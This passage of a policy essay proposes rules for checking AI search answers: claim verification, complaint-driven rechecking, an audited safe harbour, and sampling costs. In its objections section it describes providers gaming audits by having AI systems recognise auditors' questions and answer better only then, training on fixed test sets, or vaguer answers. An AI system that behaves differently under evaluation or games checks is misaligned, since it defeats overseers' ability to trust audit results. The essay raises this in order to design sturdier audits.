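| Log | Claim, source text, checker version, score and action taken | Complaint, evidence, source text, decision and later matches | Random sample of answers with their source text |
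| If a claim fails | The provider shows only the link, or keeps a safety warning with a label | The provider removes the claim and blocks new versions of it | The provider corrects it |
| If the provider fails | It switches off AI answers on that subject until it passes | It pays fixed compensation and can't plead ignorance in court | It loses protection for new answers |

A rule that requires checking before display has to apply to the claims in an answer rather than to the question, since a harmless question can have a dangerous answer. It also has to count high-risk claims without citations as failures, or a provider could avoid the check by leaving citations out.

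Safety warnings need separate treatment, because deleting one could do more harm than showing it with a label.

The regulator would want to limit both kinds of error, but it can't set the limits freely. None of the eight LLM judges that Leung and colleagues tested kept both error rates below 10%. A regulator that required both to be below 10% would therefore be banning AI answers on these subjects until checkers improved. If it chooses to do that, it should say so openly.

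A minimum rule could start with the simple text searches for quotations and for the names of people accused of wrongdoing, and add one for drug doses. A fuller check could follow when checkers are good enough.

Testing is affordable. To estimate a false acceptance rate of about 10% to within two percentage points, an auditor needs about 860 unsupported claims. If 43% of health claims are unsupported, the auditor would have to label about 2,000 claims to find that many, which would cost $8,000 under the labour assumptions used earlier for the small chatbot. Medical experts would charge several times more.

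**Rechecking after notice.** The complaint should identify the statement, the search that produced it and the reason it is wrong. The provider then compares the statement with the full text of its sources, considers any evidence that the sources are wrong, and replies with reasons by a deadline. The deadline might be two working days if the statement accuses someone of a crime. The Munich court considered this kind of comparison feasible for Google. At about $20 per complaint, handling a million complaints a year would cost about $20 million.

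The CMA's worry about billions of websites applies less to this rule, which is for people who can point to a specific false and harmful statement. The CMA was considering publishers with complaints about attribution. We can still only guess how many complaints this rule would produce, and companies might file thousands to get rid of bad reviews.

For the safe harbour, the auditor should measure what users see and let the provider choose its tools. A company might meet the limit with an excellent checker or with a model that rarely goes beyond its sources.

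Suppose a rule allows at most 1% of displayed claims to be unsupported. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, an auditor who examines 5,000 claims can accept no more than 38 unsupported ones. The labels must be extremely accurate. If labellers wrongly mark 2% of supported claims as unsupported, they will report about 100 failures for a provider whose claims were all supported. The regulator would have to pay for a second check of every apparent failure, or set a higher limit.

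A 1% limit on unsupported claims would still allow 90 billion of them a year from a search engine that produces nine trillion claims annually.

The protection would also have gaps, and might do little for a company like Google in Europe. Under the European Union directive, national law can't limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, so a member state couldn't extend the safe harbour to product liability claims. A safe harbour against negligence claims also wouldn't stop German courts from ordering a provider to remove a false statement, because those orders don't depend on fault.

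### Objections to these rules

A provider could satisfy a badly written rule without protecting anybody. It might run the cheapest checker, ignore the results, as Amazon's "None" setting allows, and then report that it had checked every answer. Rules about process are especially easy to satisfy this way, and both the CMA's order and DeepSeek's promises are partly about process. The best remedy is to audit the sentences that reach users, since a log nobody reads doesn't improve them. That works for the first and third rules. For the second, the auditor has to redo a sample of the provider's decisions, which is slower but harder to fake.

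An AI provider could program its system to recognise an auditor's questions and answer them more accurately, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. It could also train its model on the test set if the set never changes. Sampling real answers after users have seen them removes most of this opportunity. The provider supplies that sample, however, so the auditor should also run searches from ordinary accounts and see whether the error rates match. People should judge whether the sources support the claims, because a model trained against an automated checker may make errors that similar checkers miss.

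A provider could pass by writing vaguer answers, and this is harder to prevent. An auditor could track how often answers contain the specific fact the user asked for, but a support score alone does not measure this.

All three rules could also suppress lawful and useful information. The first would remove some supported claims and many true claims that the cited page doesn't mention. Under the second, someone who really was convicted of a crime could complain until the provider removed the statement, because removing a sentence is easier than arguing about it. The table therefore includes test complaints about true statements, which would reveal a provider that removes whatever anyone objects to. Providers should also have to publish how much they withhold, and the ordinary links should stay on the page.

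Those measures reduce the loss but do not eliminate it. In the United States, a law that ordered companies to withhold lawful sentences would probably also face a First Amendment challenge. A voluntary safe harbour would be easier to defend, but it would protect companies only against the kinds of claim that are already difficult to pursue in American courts.

**A minimum rule would give large firms an advantage.** Google can afford auditors, labellers and years of stored source text, while a small company might give up on health answers altogether. A levy proportional to the number of answers each company gives could pay for the labelling, so that every company's product is still tested. This would be better than certifying a few checkers that everyone could buy, because a checker's accuracy on one product is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

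Exempting small companies from the first rule is risky, because a small medical chatbot can give a fatal answer as easily as a large search engine. Small companies could instead follow a lighter version that requires only the simple checks on names, quotations and doses. Whatever exemption they get, all the large competitors should have to publish the same figures, which would also address the CMA's concern about singling out Google.

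The last objection applies mainly to the safe harbour. A provider could meet the overall limit and still be careless about the claims that matter most. If one claim in a thousand concerns allergies, half of the allergy claims could be unsupported and the overall unsupported rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. Separate limits for each high-risk subject would help, and so would ending the protection for any claim the provider has had notice of.

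A weaker form of protection could presume that a provider took reasonable care if it passed the audit, unless a claimant proved that the provider knew of a particular fault or ignored an obvious one. Providers would find this less attractive because they would still have to defend some cases in court. But a company that knew its system confused people with the same surname, and did nothing because its average results were good, shouldn't be able to end a lawsuit by showing that it passed the audit.
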